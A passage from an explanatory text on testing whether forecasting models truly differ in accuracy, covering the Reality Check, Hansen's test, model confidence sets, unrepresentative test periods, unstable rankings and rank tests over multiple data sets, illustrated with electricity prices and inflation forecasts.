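$$H_0:\ \max_{k}\ E(d_{k,t}) \le 0$$

The bootstrap version of the test has these steps:

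1. Compute each candidate's mean difference $\bar d_k$ and the statistic $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
2. Draw a block-bootstrap resample of days, using the same days for every candidate.
3. Recompute each mean on the resample, subtract the original $\bar d_k$, multiply by $\sqrt{n}$ and keep the largest result across candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times.
5. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are greater than $V$.

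As in the paired bootstrap, resampling the same days for every candidate preserves the correlation between candidates. If 20 models are nearly identical, their resampled means move together, and the maximum of those means is barely larger than it would be for one model.

White applied the test to daily returns on the S&P 500. The benchmark forecast a constant return. Each candidate was a regression on three of 29 indicators that commodity traders use, such as recent price momentum, which gave 3,654 combinations. The test period covered 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994.

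| Measure | Benchmark | Best of 3,654 | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the market predicted correctly | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.0036 | 0.20 |
| RMSE of the daily return | 0.00641 | 0.00637 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Judged alone, the winning model had a p-value of 0.0036, which is strong evidence that it could predict the market's direction. Accounting for the search raises the p-value to 0.20, so an advantage of that size is unremarkable. Bonferroni's correction would be far harsher, multiplying 0.0036 by 3,654 and leaving no evidence. Searching all 3,654 regressions raised the p-value only about as much as searching 63 independent candidates would have, because many of the regressions made similar forecasts.

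A modeller can also add candidates after the test. With only $V$, the bootstrap maxima and the seed that generated the resamples, the modeller can update each maximum to include the new candidate. Several teams can therefore share one running correction without exchanging their forecasts.

### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

The Reality Check loses power when the list includes poor candidates, because step 3 recentres every candidate's mean to zero. This treats even clearly worse candidates as equal to the benchmark.

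Suppose one serious candidate in the electricity example has a standard error of 0.48 euros, and a modeller adds ten poor ones. Each poor model loses to the benchmark by 5 euros on average, and its daily loss differences vary three times as much, so its standard error is 1.45 euros. After recentring, the largest of the ten means exceeds 3.7 euros 5% of the time if they are independent. Adding the poor models therefore raises the observed gap that the serious candidate needs from 0.79 to 3.7 euros.

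Peter Hansen's 2005 test keeps the same null hypothesis but makes two changes:

1. Divide each mean difference by its standard error before taking the maximum. The statistic is the largest of these ratios, or zero if all are negative.
2. In the bootstrap, recentre a candidate to zero only if its ratio is above $-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$. Worse candidates keep their observed negative mean, so they almost never produce the largest value.

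The first change alone would lower the required gap in the example from 3.7 to about 1.26 euros. For 90 days the cutoff is −1.73. The ten poor candidates have ratios of about −3.45, so the second change practically removes them, and the required gap returns to about 0.79 euros.

arch's *Module Reference*, the documentation of a Python statistics package, describes Hansen's test as an improved version of the Reality Check. The package also lets users call it under the name RealityCheck, so a paper that reports a "Reality Check" p-value may have used either test.

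A significant result from either test means that at least one candidate beats the benchmark. Stepwise versions identify which ones do by setting aside the candidates that pass, recomputing the threshold for the rest, and repeating until no more pass.

### A few models that contain the benchmark

A benchmark nested in the candidates has the advantage in MSE that the Clark-West adjustment removes, and the Reality Check doesn't correct for it. Hubrich and West (2008), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, found in simulations that the Reality Check rejects too rarely in this situation, and far too rarely in small samples. White's 3,654 regressions all contained the constant benchmark, so the squared-error p-value of 0.37 may be somewhat too high.

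For a few larger models, Hubrich and West propose a simpler test that needs no bootstrap. Its null hypothesis is that none of the extra variables improves the forecasts.

1. Compute the Clark-West statistic for each larger model against the benchmark.
2. Take the largest of these statistics.
3. Estimate the correlations between them, draw 50,000 sets of normal variables with those correlations, and record the largest value in each set.
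4. Reject the null hypothesis at the 10% level if the statistic in step 2 exceeds 90% of the recorded values.

With two larger models, the 10% threshold is 1.63 if their statistics are uncorrelated and 1.28, the same as for a single model, if they are perfectly correlated. In the simulations of one-step forecasts, this test rejected slightly too rarely but had more power than the Reality Check and two chi-squared tests. A chi-squared test also responds to larger models that do unusually badly, which reduces its power when the only question is whether any of them does better.

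### The model confidence set

Sometimes there is no natural benchmark, and the modeller wants to know which candidates could be the best. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose a procedure that removes models until the data can no longer separate those that remain:

1. Start with all the candidates.
2. Test the null hypothesis that every model in the set has the same expected loss.
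3. If the test rejects it, remove the model with the worst relative performance and return to step 2.
4. If the test does not reject it, stop. The remaining models are the model confidence set.

The statistic in step 2 can be the gap between the best and worst models divided by its standard error, with a threshold from a block bootstrap. Consider an example with five models and 90 test days. For simplicity, the models' scores vary independently, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 0.48 euros, as in the electricity example. The thresholds then come from a standard table instead of a bootstrap. The MAEs are 9.5 for B, 10.0 for A, 10.3 for C, 11.0 for D and 12.5 for the naive forecast.

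| Round | Models in the set | Gap between best and worst (euros) | 5% threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C, D, naive | 3.0 | 1.32 | Remove the naive forecast |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | 1.5 | 1.24 | Remove D |
| 3 | B, A, C | 0.8 | 1.13 | Stop |

The 95% model confidence set is therefore B, A and C. In a long enough sample, a set built this way contains the best model at least 95% of the time. Errors do not accumulate over the successive tests because, if the data are informative enough to remove all the inferior models first, the procedure can drop a best model only in the round where just the best models remain. That test has a 5% chance of a false rejection, and if it doesn't reject, the procedure stops.

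On a short test set this argument is weaker, because the tests may lack the power to remove inferior models, which usually leaves a large set. With the same five MAEs over 660 days, the thresholds in the last two rounds would be 0.42 and 0.35 euros, and only B would remain. So the survival of A and C after 90 days does not show that they are as good as B. Hansen and colleagues regard keeping more models when data are limited as a strength of the method, since a criterion that always picks one winner would pick B in both cases and give no sign that 90 days were too few. Adding candidates also raises the threshold: with 20 models instead of five, the first threshold would be about 1.7 euros, so D could have survived if no model had been much worse than it.

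A large model confidence set can still exclude some models. Hansen and colleagues re-examined US inflation forecasts over two periods. The set was small in the first period, when inflation was volatile, and large in the second, when inflation was smooth and the data contained little information about which models were best. A forecast that repeated the previous month's inflation was outside the set in both periods, while one that repeated the past year's inflation had the lowest MSE in the second. This difference explained why two earlier studies, each using a different one of these "no-change" forecasts, disagreed about whether economic models could beat such a forecast.

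The size of a model confidence set also depends on the loss function. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (Yao, Chi and Gao, 2026) compares a new model of next-day share price variance with five older ones on 17 stock indices, using 90% confidence sets. With absolute error, none of the older models stayed in the set for any index, but with squared error, each stayed in for 12 or 13 of the 17. The test periods covered about half of each index's history, so the samples were not short. A likely reason for the difference is that a few turbulent days dominate the squared errors. A reader who saw only the squared-error sets might wrongly conclude that the models are nearly interchangeable.

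The surviving set can also change with the bootstrap's block length, which Nguyen's Python package leaves to the user.

### Searches that nobody reports

All these corrections need the full list of candidates. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud that works by hiding that list. A manager emails a market forecast to 1,024 people, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month after that, the manager does the same with only the people whose last forecast was correct. After ten months, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to invest.

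Tuning on the test set can have a similar effect, even without any intent to deceive. If a modeller tries 100 settings of a network, scores each on the same 90 days and reports only the best, its expected advantage from luck alone is up to 1.21 euros. Bailey and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting in a backtest without knowing the number of trials. For a public data set, the trials include those of other researchers, who may not have published their failures.

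If the modeller has saved the errors from every setting, the Reality Check or Hansen's test can include them all. Otherwise, the modeller can choose the settings on a validation period and score only the winner on the test set. In a simulation by Bailey and colleagues, the best of 1,000 random walks typically had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half of the data, which was used to select it, and about zero in the second half. Fresh data remove the selection bias, but holding them out leaves fewer days for the test. If a modeller with 90 days uses half for choosing and half for testing, the standard error of the final comparison rises from 0.48 to 0.68 euros.

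### Choosing the split date

A modeller can also search over the start date of the test period. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016) complain in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* that most forecasting studies give no clear reason for the date they choose. Modellers often train on two thirds or more of the record, but only out of habit.

Suppose a modeller has 720 days of forecasts from two equally good models and tests the difference on the last 720, 360, 180 and 90 days, each time at the two-sided 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, which is lower than for four independent tests because these share data, but still well above 5%. Testing only the last 90 and the last 45 days gives a chance of about 8%.

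As in the Reality Check, the correction compares the most extreme statistic over all the dates with its distribution when the models are equally good. For the four dates above, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.4. If the true gap is constant and large enough to give 80% power on the full 720 days, the correction reduces the power to roughly two thirds. Restoring 80% power would take a test period about a third longer.

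Hansen and Timmermann published a method in 2012 that adjusts p-values for the choice of split date, and Rossi and Inoue published a similar one that year. Brooks and colleagues remove the choice by starting forecasts at the earliest origin at which the models can be fitted. They weight each squared error in inverse proportion to the variance of the forecast error at that origin, so early forecasts, which rely on few observations, count for less. In their simulations with small samples, this method picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual split.

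They acknowledge having no proof that these weights are optimal. The formula also assumes a correctly specified linear regression, and no equivalent exists for most neural networks. Users of such models can instead fix the split date before they see any scores, or report the result for every date they tried.

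## When a few months are not typical of what follows

Fixing the split date in advance stops a modeller from choosing a flattering test period, but the period may still be unusual. If the record ends in August, the last 90 days fall in summer, and the comparison shows only which model forecasts better in summer.

### A small sample and an unrepresentative one

A short test period gives an imprecise estimate of the mean loss difference, which the standard error accounts for. The period may also differ from the one in which people will use the forecasts. No test on the same data can detect this difference, because the data contain no examples of the later conditions.

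Suppose that in the electricity price example, model B is better by 1.5 euros in summer, model A is better by 2.5 euros in winter, and they are equally good in spring and autumn. Over a whole year, A is ahead by 0.25 euros on average. A 90-day summer test has a standard error of 0.48 euros, so it would typically show B ahead with a p-value of about 0.002. That result would be correct for summer but not for the whole year. Testing on ten summers would cut the standard error to 0.15 euros and make the p-value tiny, but B would still appear to be ahead by 1.5 euros.

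### Four weeks of electricity prices

Test periods with both faults are customary in research on forecasting electricity prices. Lago and colleagues cite 20 studies that used the usual test set of four weeks, one from each season. Some of the deep-learning papers they reviewed tested on only two weeks, one week or a single day. They give three reasons why four weeks are not enough.

Testing on one week from each season leaves room for cherry-picking, because with 13 weeks in each season there are 28,561 ways to choose the four weeks. In the running example, the mean loss difference over a single week has a standard error of about 1.6 euros. If someone picked the week in each season that most favoured one of two equally good models, that model would appear ahead by about 2.7 euros on average, more than a quarter of its MAE. Lago and colleagues expect most researchers not to cherry-pick, but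 argue that a four-week standard makes it easy.

Choosing the weeks at random removes that bias but doesn't make them representative. Some winter weeks have plenty of wind and sun and others have little of either, so no single week can represent the season.

Rare events, such as several power plants being under maintenance at once, can also have very large effects on prices. If such an event affects two weeks of the year, four randomly chosen weeks have only about a 15% chance of including either of them.

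Lago and colleagues therefore recommend a test period of at least one year. Their public benchmark has six years of data from each of five markets (the Nordic countries, Belgium, France, Germany and a zone in Illinois) and uses the last 104 weeks of each as the test period. They use whole weeks so that every weekday counts equally, in case some, such as Mondays, are harder to forecast. The markets differ in how often prices spike or turn negative, so a model is less likely to win just because it suits one market.

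### How recent studies choose their test periods

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 meet the one-year minimum. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (Lebedev, Das and colleagues, 2025) tests on the German market from December 2023 to November 2024. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) holds out all of 2025 for Great Britain. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) tests on 730 days, and *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) tests on three years.

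*Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) has the longest of these test periods, 1,461 days, and covers Germany and Spain. In Spain, its combined forecast had a significantly lower MAE than the best single model at every time scale from hourly to daily. In Germany, the improvement was significant only for hourly prices. If the study had covered only Spain, its results would have supported a stronger claim, even with four years of test data.

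These examples don't show how common short tests still are. A table in *Deep Learning for Electricity Price Forecasting*, a review by Yu, Bunn and colleagues (2026), lists the market, network type, loss function and country for each of 49 studies, but not the length of the test period.

Even a full year may be unusual. In the British data, the median price stayed within a range of about 18 pounds per megawatt-hour from 2023 to 2025, but the annual maximum rose from 260 to 620 pounds and the share of hours with negative prices rose from 0.98% to 1.70%. One year may therefore represent ordinary prices fairly well but not extremes. Lebedev and colleagues point out that negative prices almost vanished in Germany between mid-2021 and December 2022, when volatility was high. In November 2024, the last month of their test period, a spell of little wind and sun pushed the price above 800 euros, which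 a test ending in October would have missed.

Results can also change from one data set to another. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) compared large pretrained models on data from a 2014 forecasting competition and on a new data set with 2025 as the test year. TOTO 1.0 was the best pretrained model on the older data but came sixth of eight on the newer data. Pan and Ezzat mention different market conditions as a possible cause. Another is that some pretrained models may have seen the older, public data during training.

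### Testing for changes in the better model

The ranking of two models can change over time, and an average over the test period hides this. Rossi (2021) points out that the ranking can change without a break in the models' parameters, and that a break doesn't always change the ranking.

The earlier example of a price that rises by 0.1 euros a day on average illustrates the first point. With 100 training days and daily shocks of standard deviation 1, a forecast of no change and a forecast of the estimated average change are equally accurate. If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles, ignoring the trend still adds 0.01 to the MSE of the no-change forecast, but estimation error now adds 0.04 to the MSE of the other. The no-change forecast is then more accurate, even though the trend is the same. Rossi therefore advises testing forecast performance directly, with local measures instead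 of averages over the whole period.

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test for this purpose. It computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic on a window of $k$ days that moves through the test period one day at a time:

$$F_s = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{k}}\sum_{t=s-k/2}^{s+k/2-1} d_t$$

Here $s$ is the middle of the window and $\hat\omega^2$ is the long-run variance estimated from the whole test period. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero on every day. The test rejects it if the largest absolute value of $F_s$ exceeds a threshold, which is higher than 1.96 because the test covers many windows. Plotting $F_s$ also shows when each model was more accurate.

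The next table gives the gap each test would need in the electricity example with 720 test days, if the estimated long-run variance is 21.

| Test | Days averaged | 5% threshold | Smallest significant gap (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano | 720 | 1.96 | 0.33 |
| Fluctuation, window of 30% | 216 | 3.01 | 0.94 |
| Fluctuation, window of 10% | 72 | 3.39 | 1.83 |

The fluctuation test is weaker than the Diebold-Mariano test when the gap is constant, but it can find a gap that exists for only part of the period or changes sign. It needs a long test period. With 90 days and a window covering 30% of them, a model would have to be ahead by about 2.7 euros for 27 days for the test to detect the gap.

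The thresholds can also be unreliable in short samples. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) reports simulations with 80 observations and no true difference between the models. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the test should have rejected 5% of the time, but it rejected 14.5% of the time with a window of 30% and 7.2% with a window of 10%. Giacomini and Rossi, by contrast, had found narrower windows less reliable.

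An alternative is to look for dates when the mean loss difference shifts. Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test allows for a single permanent change in the ranking. Martins and Perron suggest applying standard tests for structural change to the loss differences in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (2015).

### Why a shifting gap weakens the Diebold-Mariano test

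The Diebold-Mariano test estimates the long-run variance of the difference in the two models' losses from deviations around its overall mean. If the true difference shifts during the test period, those deviations include the shift, so the test counts the change as random noise.

Suppose model A is better by 1 euro on average for the first 360 days of the electricity example, and model B is better by 1 euro on average for the next 360. The average gap over all 720 days is zero, so a test at the 5% level should reject equal average accuracy 5% of the time. But the shift adds about 1 to the estimated autocovariance at every short lag. With a Bartlett window of 25 lags, the estimated long-run variance rises from about 21 to about 45, and the false-rejection rate falls to roughly 0.4%. The larger standard error also makes real average differences harder to detect.

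In *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, Harvey and colleagues correct this by measuring how far each loss difference deviates from the average of the loss differences around its date. They simulated 150 independent loss differences with a standard deviation of 1 and an expected value that moved smoothly from $-a$ to $a$, so the models were equally accurate on average.

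| Size of the shift, $a$ | False rejections, standard test | False rejections, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The corrected test performs slightly worse than the standard test when the loss differences are autocorrelated. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 and no shift, the corrected test rejected 7.1% of the time and the standard test 5.9%.

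Harvey and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts of UK house prices over 132 quarters from 1991 to 2023. One model used only past price growth and the other used changes in the ratio of rents to prices. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the price-only model had the lower MAE. The one-sided p-value was 0.21 with the standard test and 0.036 with the corrected one.

However, the local averages show that the price-only model's advantage came early in the period. The models were then about equal for most of the record, and the rent model was ahead near the end. Someone choosing a model in 2024 based on the significant average difference would have picked the one that had recently done worse. Harvey and colleagues stress that their hypothesis concerns only the period tested and that the result may differ in another period.

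### A very large, very short shock

The Covid-19 recession caused a different problem, because forecast errors were enormous for only two or three quarters. One extreme loss difference can make the Diebold-Mariano test almost incapable of rejecting equal accuracy. Suppose one of $n$ loss differences is a huge positive value $D$ and the rest are negligible. Their mean is $D/n$ and their variance is about $D^2/n$, so the standard error of the mean is about $\sqrt{D^2/n^2} = D/n$. The statistic is therefore close to 1 however large $D$ is, which is below the rejection threshold of about 2.

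*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (by Iacone, Rossini and Viselli) illustrates this with estimates of US nominal GDP growth in the current quarter. It compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a deliberately poor benchmark that always predicts zero growth.

| Period | RMSE, survey | RMSE, zero growth | DM statistic | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
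| 2000 to 2019 | 0.61 | 1.29 | −5.76 | ±2.26 |
| 2000 to the third quarter of 2020 | 0.77 | 1.94 | −1.75 | ±2.25 |

Adding three quarters of 2020 lowered the ratio of the survey's RMSE to the benchmark's from 47% to 40%, but the difference in accuracy was no longer significant. The mean gap in squared error grew from about 1.3 to 3.2, while its estimated standard error grew about eightfold. The fluctuation test remained significant with a 10% window but not with a 30% window.

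Iacone, Rossini and Viselli confirmed the effect in simulations modelled on these data. One forecast was always better than the other, and by a larger margin during a three-quarter shock at the end. The Diebold-Mariano test detected the difference only 0.5% of the time.

If the date of the shock is known, they suggest a test that Donald Andrews published in 2003, which compares the loss differences during the shock with their usual variation. If the date is unknown, a simpler check compares the largest squared loss difference in a recent stretch with the largest in the earlier data. If nothing has changed, the largest of 83 values has a 3.6% chance (3/83) of being among the last three. In the survey example, the largest gap in 2020 was about 16 times the largest in the previous twenty years.

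They recommend leaving such short periods out of the main test. This is reasonable if an outside event, such as the start of the pandemic, defines the dates, and if the modeller reports the excluded quarters separately, since forecasts often matter most in a crisis. In the three quarters of 2020, the survey's squared errors added up to about 20 and the benchmark's to about 180. That difference is useful to know, but three quarters of one crisis can't show how the two would compare in the next.

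### Rolling origins over several years

The practical answer to changing conditions is to repeat the forecasts from many origins over several years and to keep enough information to see where each model did well:

1. Start at the earliest origin that leaves enough training data, and continue for at least a year, preferably several.
2. At each origin, use only the data available at that time, and refit the models as often as their users would.
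3. Store both losses with the date, the season and any relevant conditions known at the origin, such as the wind forecast.
4. Report the mean loss difference and its confidence interval for the whole period, for each year, and for each season or regime (a lasting state of the market, such as a fuel crisis).
5. State which conditions the test covered and which it did not.

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, refitted eight models of US inflation every month from February 2007, using only the figures published by each date. For forecasts three months ahead, they plotted the RMSE of four models over a moving 24-month window. The lines for the naive forecast and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, crossed repeatedly. All four models' errors jumped when inflation surged in 2021, and that episode dominates the scores for the whole period.

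A claim about winters needs several winters, because each has its own weather and fuel prices. If the expected gap varies from winter to winter with standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error for winters in general, using $W$ winters of 90 days, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{90W} + \frac{\tau^2}{W}}$$

With the running example's long-run variance of 21 and a $\tau$ of 0.6 euros, this standard error is 0.77 euros for one winter and 0.44 euros for three. The usual standard error for one winter, 0.48 euros, covers only the uncertainty about that particular winter.

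Splitting the results by regime needs care. Pan and Ezzat score forecasts separately for price spikes, which they define as the highest and lowest 5% of prices in the test period. *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (2026), a study of the Australian market, also scores the top and bottom 5%, as well as each half-hour of the day. Scores on extreme prices describe a model's errors on those prices, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model. A model that always forecasts 100 euros too much would look good on the highest prices, although nobody could know in advance when to use it. This definition also counts a tenth of all hours as spikes, even in a calm year. Regimes defined by information available when the forecast is made, such as a forecast of low wind, avoid both problems and give the user a rule to follow.

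The final statement can then be specific, such as "For day-ahead German prices from 2023 to 2025, model B had a lower MAE every summer, the models were about equal in winter, and the test included no gas shortage." Someone who expects a gas shortage would know that the comparison offers little guidance.

### Overlapping windows add rows but little information

Rolling origins can make a short test set look much larger than it is. Suppose a model forecasts the next 30 days from each possible origin in a 90-day test period. This gives 61 complete forecast windows and 1,830 forecasts, but they all concern the same 90 prices, and only three windows fit in the period without overlapping. Forecasting the same day at several horizons is useful for comparing horizons, but it adds no new weather or seasons.

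*Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) avoids part of the problem by testing one average loss per day. Its main test does not account for correlation between days, but it checks the results with a seven-lag variance estimate and with a bootstrap that resamples blocks of seven days.

At long horizons, even decades of data can amount to a small sample. Agyekum and Obese have 204 monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead, but these span only about 17 non-overlapping years. Their best machine-learning model had an RMSE of 1.30 percentage points, a third lower than the 1.94 of a traditional model based on unemployment, but the Diebold-Mariano test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.22.

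## Comparing models over many series and data sets

A modeller who can't get more years of data can often get more series, such as prices from other markets or sales of other products. This can make up for a short test period if the models' relative performance varies independently from one series to the next. It helps much less if the same cold spell, crisis or holiday affects every series.

### What a hundred correlated series are worth

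Suppose models A and B from the electricity example forecast prices in $N$ markets over the same 90 days. In each market the mean loss difference has variance $v$, and the means of any two markets have correlation $r$. The sum over all markets has $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, so the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{Nv + N(N-1)rv}{N^2} = \frac{v}{N}\,[1+(N-1)r] \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

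Here $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent series that would give the same precision. For 100 series with a correlation of 0.3, it is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between series | 10 series | 100 series | 1,000 series | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
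| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent series is at most $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between series. In the electricity example, one market has a standard error of 0.48 euros over 90 days. Averaging over a hundred independent markets would reduce it to 0.05, but with a correlation of 0.3 between markets it would fall only to 0.27.

Detecting a true gap of 0.5 euros with 80% power takes about 660 days of data from one market, or 90 days from 7.3 independent markets. If the correlation between markets is 0.1, 90 days of data from 25 markets are enough. If it is 0.3, the test would have to run for about 200 days even with an unlimited number of markets.

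The correlation that matters is between the loss differences, not between the series. German and French prices may rise together in a cold week, but if the cold raises both models' errors equally, the increase cancels out of the loss difference. If the cold raises model B's errors less than model A's in every market, the loss differences move together. Adding series also cannot supply conditions missing from the test period, so a hundred markets observed over one summer provide no winter data.

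A claim about other markets has a further source of uncertainty, because the true gap differs from market to market, just as it can from winter to winter. If the gap varies across markets with a standard deviation of 0.8 euros, this part of the standard error is 0.8/√10, or 0.25 euros, for a sample of ten markets, and only adding more markets can reduce it.

### One test for series that share their dates

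If all the series cover the same dates, the modeller can handle the correlation between them without estimating it:

1. Divide the losses in each series by a measure of its scale, such as the naive forecast's MAE in the training period, so that expensive markets don't dominate.
2. For each date, average the scaled loss differences over all the series.
3. Run a Diebold-Mariano test on the daily averages, allowing for autocorrelation.

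The earlier section combined the 24 hours of a day in the same way. If B does better in every market on some day, that day counts as one large average, not as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. In the example with 100 markets and a correlation of 0.3, a test that treated the 9,000 market-days as independent would use a standard error of 0.03 euros, about eight times too small.

### Counting wins with the sign test

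Machine-learning benchmarks usually combine unrelated data sets with different dates and units. The average error over these data sets can depend mostly on one of them. In a 2025 preprint, Brigato and colleagues trained five neural networks on 14 data sets. One network, TimeMixer, failed to converge on the exchange-rate data, which raised its average MSE to 2,408, while the other four each averaged less than 0.8. TimeMixer's average rank was 3.0, the middle of the range from 1 to 5.

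Ranks and wins avoid this problem because one disastrous score counts no more than any other last place. The sign test compares two models by counting wins:

1. Give each model one score on each data set.
2. Count the data sets on which each model has the lower error, and split any ties evenly.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each model had a 50% chance of winning each data set.

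Brigato and colleagues illustrated the test with iPatch, their modification of an existing network called iTransformer. iPatch won on 11 of the 14 data sets, and they reported a significant p-value of 0.05. There are 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 470 ways to win at least 11 of 14, out of $2^{14}$ = 16,384 possible sequences of wins and losses, which gives a probability of 0.029. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives 0.057, so the result just misses the 5% level, which would take 12 wins.

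It was also the only significant result among 15 pairs of models. If all six models were equally good and the pairs were independent, the chance of one or more splits at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would be 59%. The pairs share models, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Bonferroni's correction for 15 pairs would require 13 wins out of 14. But iPatch was designed to improve on iTransformer, so this was the natural pair to test. If Brigato and colleagues had chosen it in advance, they would not have needed a correction, though the p-value would still have been 0.057.

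The sign test also assumes that the data sets are independent. Four of the 14 contain readings from electricity transformers, and two of those four record the same equipment as the other two, but every 15 minutes instead of every hour. iPatch won on all four. Counting them as one data set leaves 8 wins out of 11 and a p-value of 0.23.

Counting wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. iPatch beat iTransformer on Australian rainfall by an MSE of 0.8489 to 0.8493, and lost on the brain-signal data by 2.13 to 1.69. The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** accounts for these sizes by ranking the differences from smallest to largest and adding up the ranks of each model's wins. For percentage differences in MSE, iPatch's three losses have ranks 11, 12 and 14, which total 37, and the ranks of its 11 wins total 68. The p-value is about 0.35.

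Even without these problems, 14 data sets would be a small sample. If one model wins on 65% of the data sets in a large population, the sign test needs about 85 data sets to detect this with 80% power.

### The Friedman test and its follow-ups

The Friedman test asks whether any of several models differ, using their average ranks:

1. On each of $N$ data sets, rank the $k$ models from 1 (lowest error) to $k$, giving tied models the average of their ranks.
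2. Compute each model's average rank $R_j$. If the models are equally good, each average should be close to $(k+1)/2$.
3. Compute the statistic below and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

As a rule of thumb, the chi-squared approximation is adequate for more than ten data sets and more than five models. Brigato and colleagues had 14 data sets and six models. The average ranks were 3.07 for iPatch, 3.43 for TimeXer, 3.50 for PatchTST, 3.57 for TimeMixer, and 3.71 for both iTransformer and DLinear. The squares of the unrounded ranks add up to 73.79, the second term in the bracket is 73.5, and the factor in front is 4, so the statistic is 1.14, with a p-value of 0.95.

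iPatch had the best average rank, and someone reporting only that could have presented it as the new leader. But six equally good models would show a wider spread of ranks 95% of the time. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland describe the Friedman statistic as too conservative and give a correction by Iman and Davenport, $(N-1)\chi^2_F/[N(k-1)-\chi^2_F]$, which follows an F distribution. Here it is 0.22, and the conclusion is the same.

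If the Friedman test rejects equality, the usual follow-up is the **Nemenyi test**, which declares two models different if their average ranks differ by more than the critical difference:

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

At the 5% level, $q$ is 2.85 for six models, so the critical difference for 14 data sets is 2.0. The largest gap in the example was 0.64, which would need about 138 data sets to be significant. "Multiple comparisons with the best" uses the same threshold but compares each model only with the one that has the best average rank. The usual chart shows an interval of half the critical difference on either side of each average rank. A model is significantly worse than the best one if their intervals do not overlap.

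The Nemenyi test's result for two models can depend on which other models are included. If A beats B on all ten data sets in a benchmark, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. If five more models are added and none ever ranks between A and B, the gap in average rank stays at 1. But the critical difference for seven models is 2.85, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between A and B. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful ways to compare every pair. A modeller interested in only a few pairs can test them directly and apply Holm's correction.

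### How the choice of data sets picks the winner

When Brigato and colleagues' original five models are compared by average MSE instead of average rank, iTransformer leads with 0.570, which is 20% lower than the 0.712 of TimeXer, in second place. Almost all of that lead comes from the brain-signal data set. Without it, the averages are 0.483 and 0.486, a difference of less than 1%.

They found similar effects when they changed the forecast horizons. On six of the data sets, leaving out one of the four horizons at a time made TimeXer the best model twice, DLinear once and iTransformer once. Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison, and no rank test can correct for it. Tuning DLinear, a simple linear model, lowered its MSE on weather data by 15%, which is more than the gap between most of the networks. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*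 (2026), extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks, and again found that slight changes to the set-up undermined the belief that new models were advancing the field.

Sensible decisions about data sets can also favour an author's own model. The paper that introduced iTransformer averaged results over the four electricity transformer data sets, because they were similar, and over horizons. This raised iTransformer's share of wins from 33% to 71%. Merging near-duplicate data sets is the right response to their dependence, but an author who decides to merge them after seeing the results can choose the version that favours their model.

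Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this selection can favor a particular model. They scored seven classical methods and six neural networks on 13 benchmark data sets using sMAPE. For each model, they looked for subsets of the data sets on which it ranked first. Papers that introduce new models typically use three to six data sets.

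With four data sets, 46% of the models could be presented as the best, and 77% as one of the best three. Going from three data sets to six cut the share that could be presented as the best from 54% to 31%, or from seven models to four. Roque and colleagues say this reduces the risk of wrongly identifying a model as the best by about 40%. But the 54% and 31% count every model that ranks first on at least one selection of data sets, so they measure what a researcher could do by deliberately choosing favorable ones. A researcher who chose the data sets at random would run a smaller risk.

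Cherry-picking data sets could make some models look better than others. Informer, a transformer network, ranked anywhere from 1 to 13 across data sets, but a paper that used five favorable ones could have shown it in first place. Exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values more weight, had one of the best typical ranks, and its rank varied much less.

### Resampling the tasks in fev-bench

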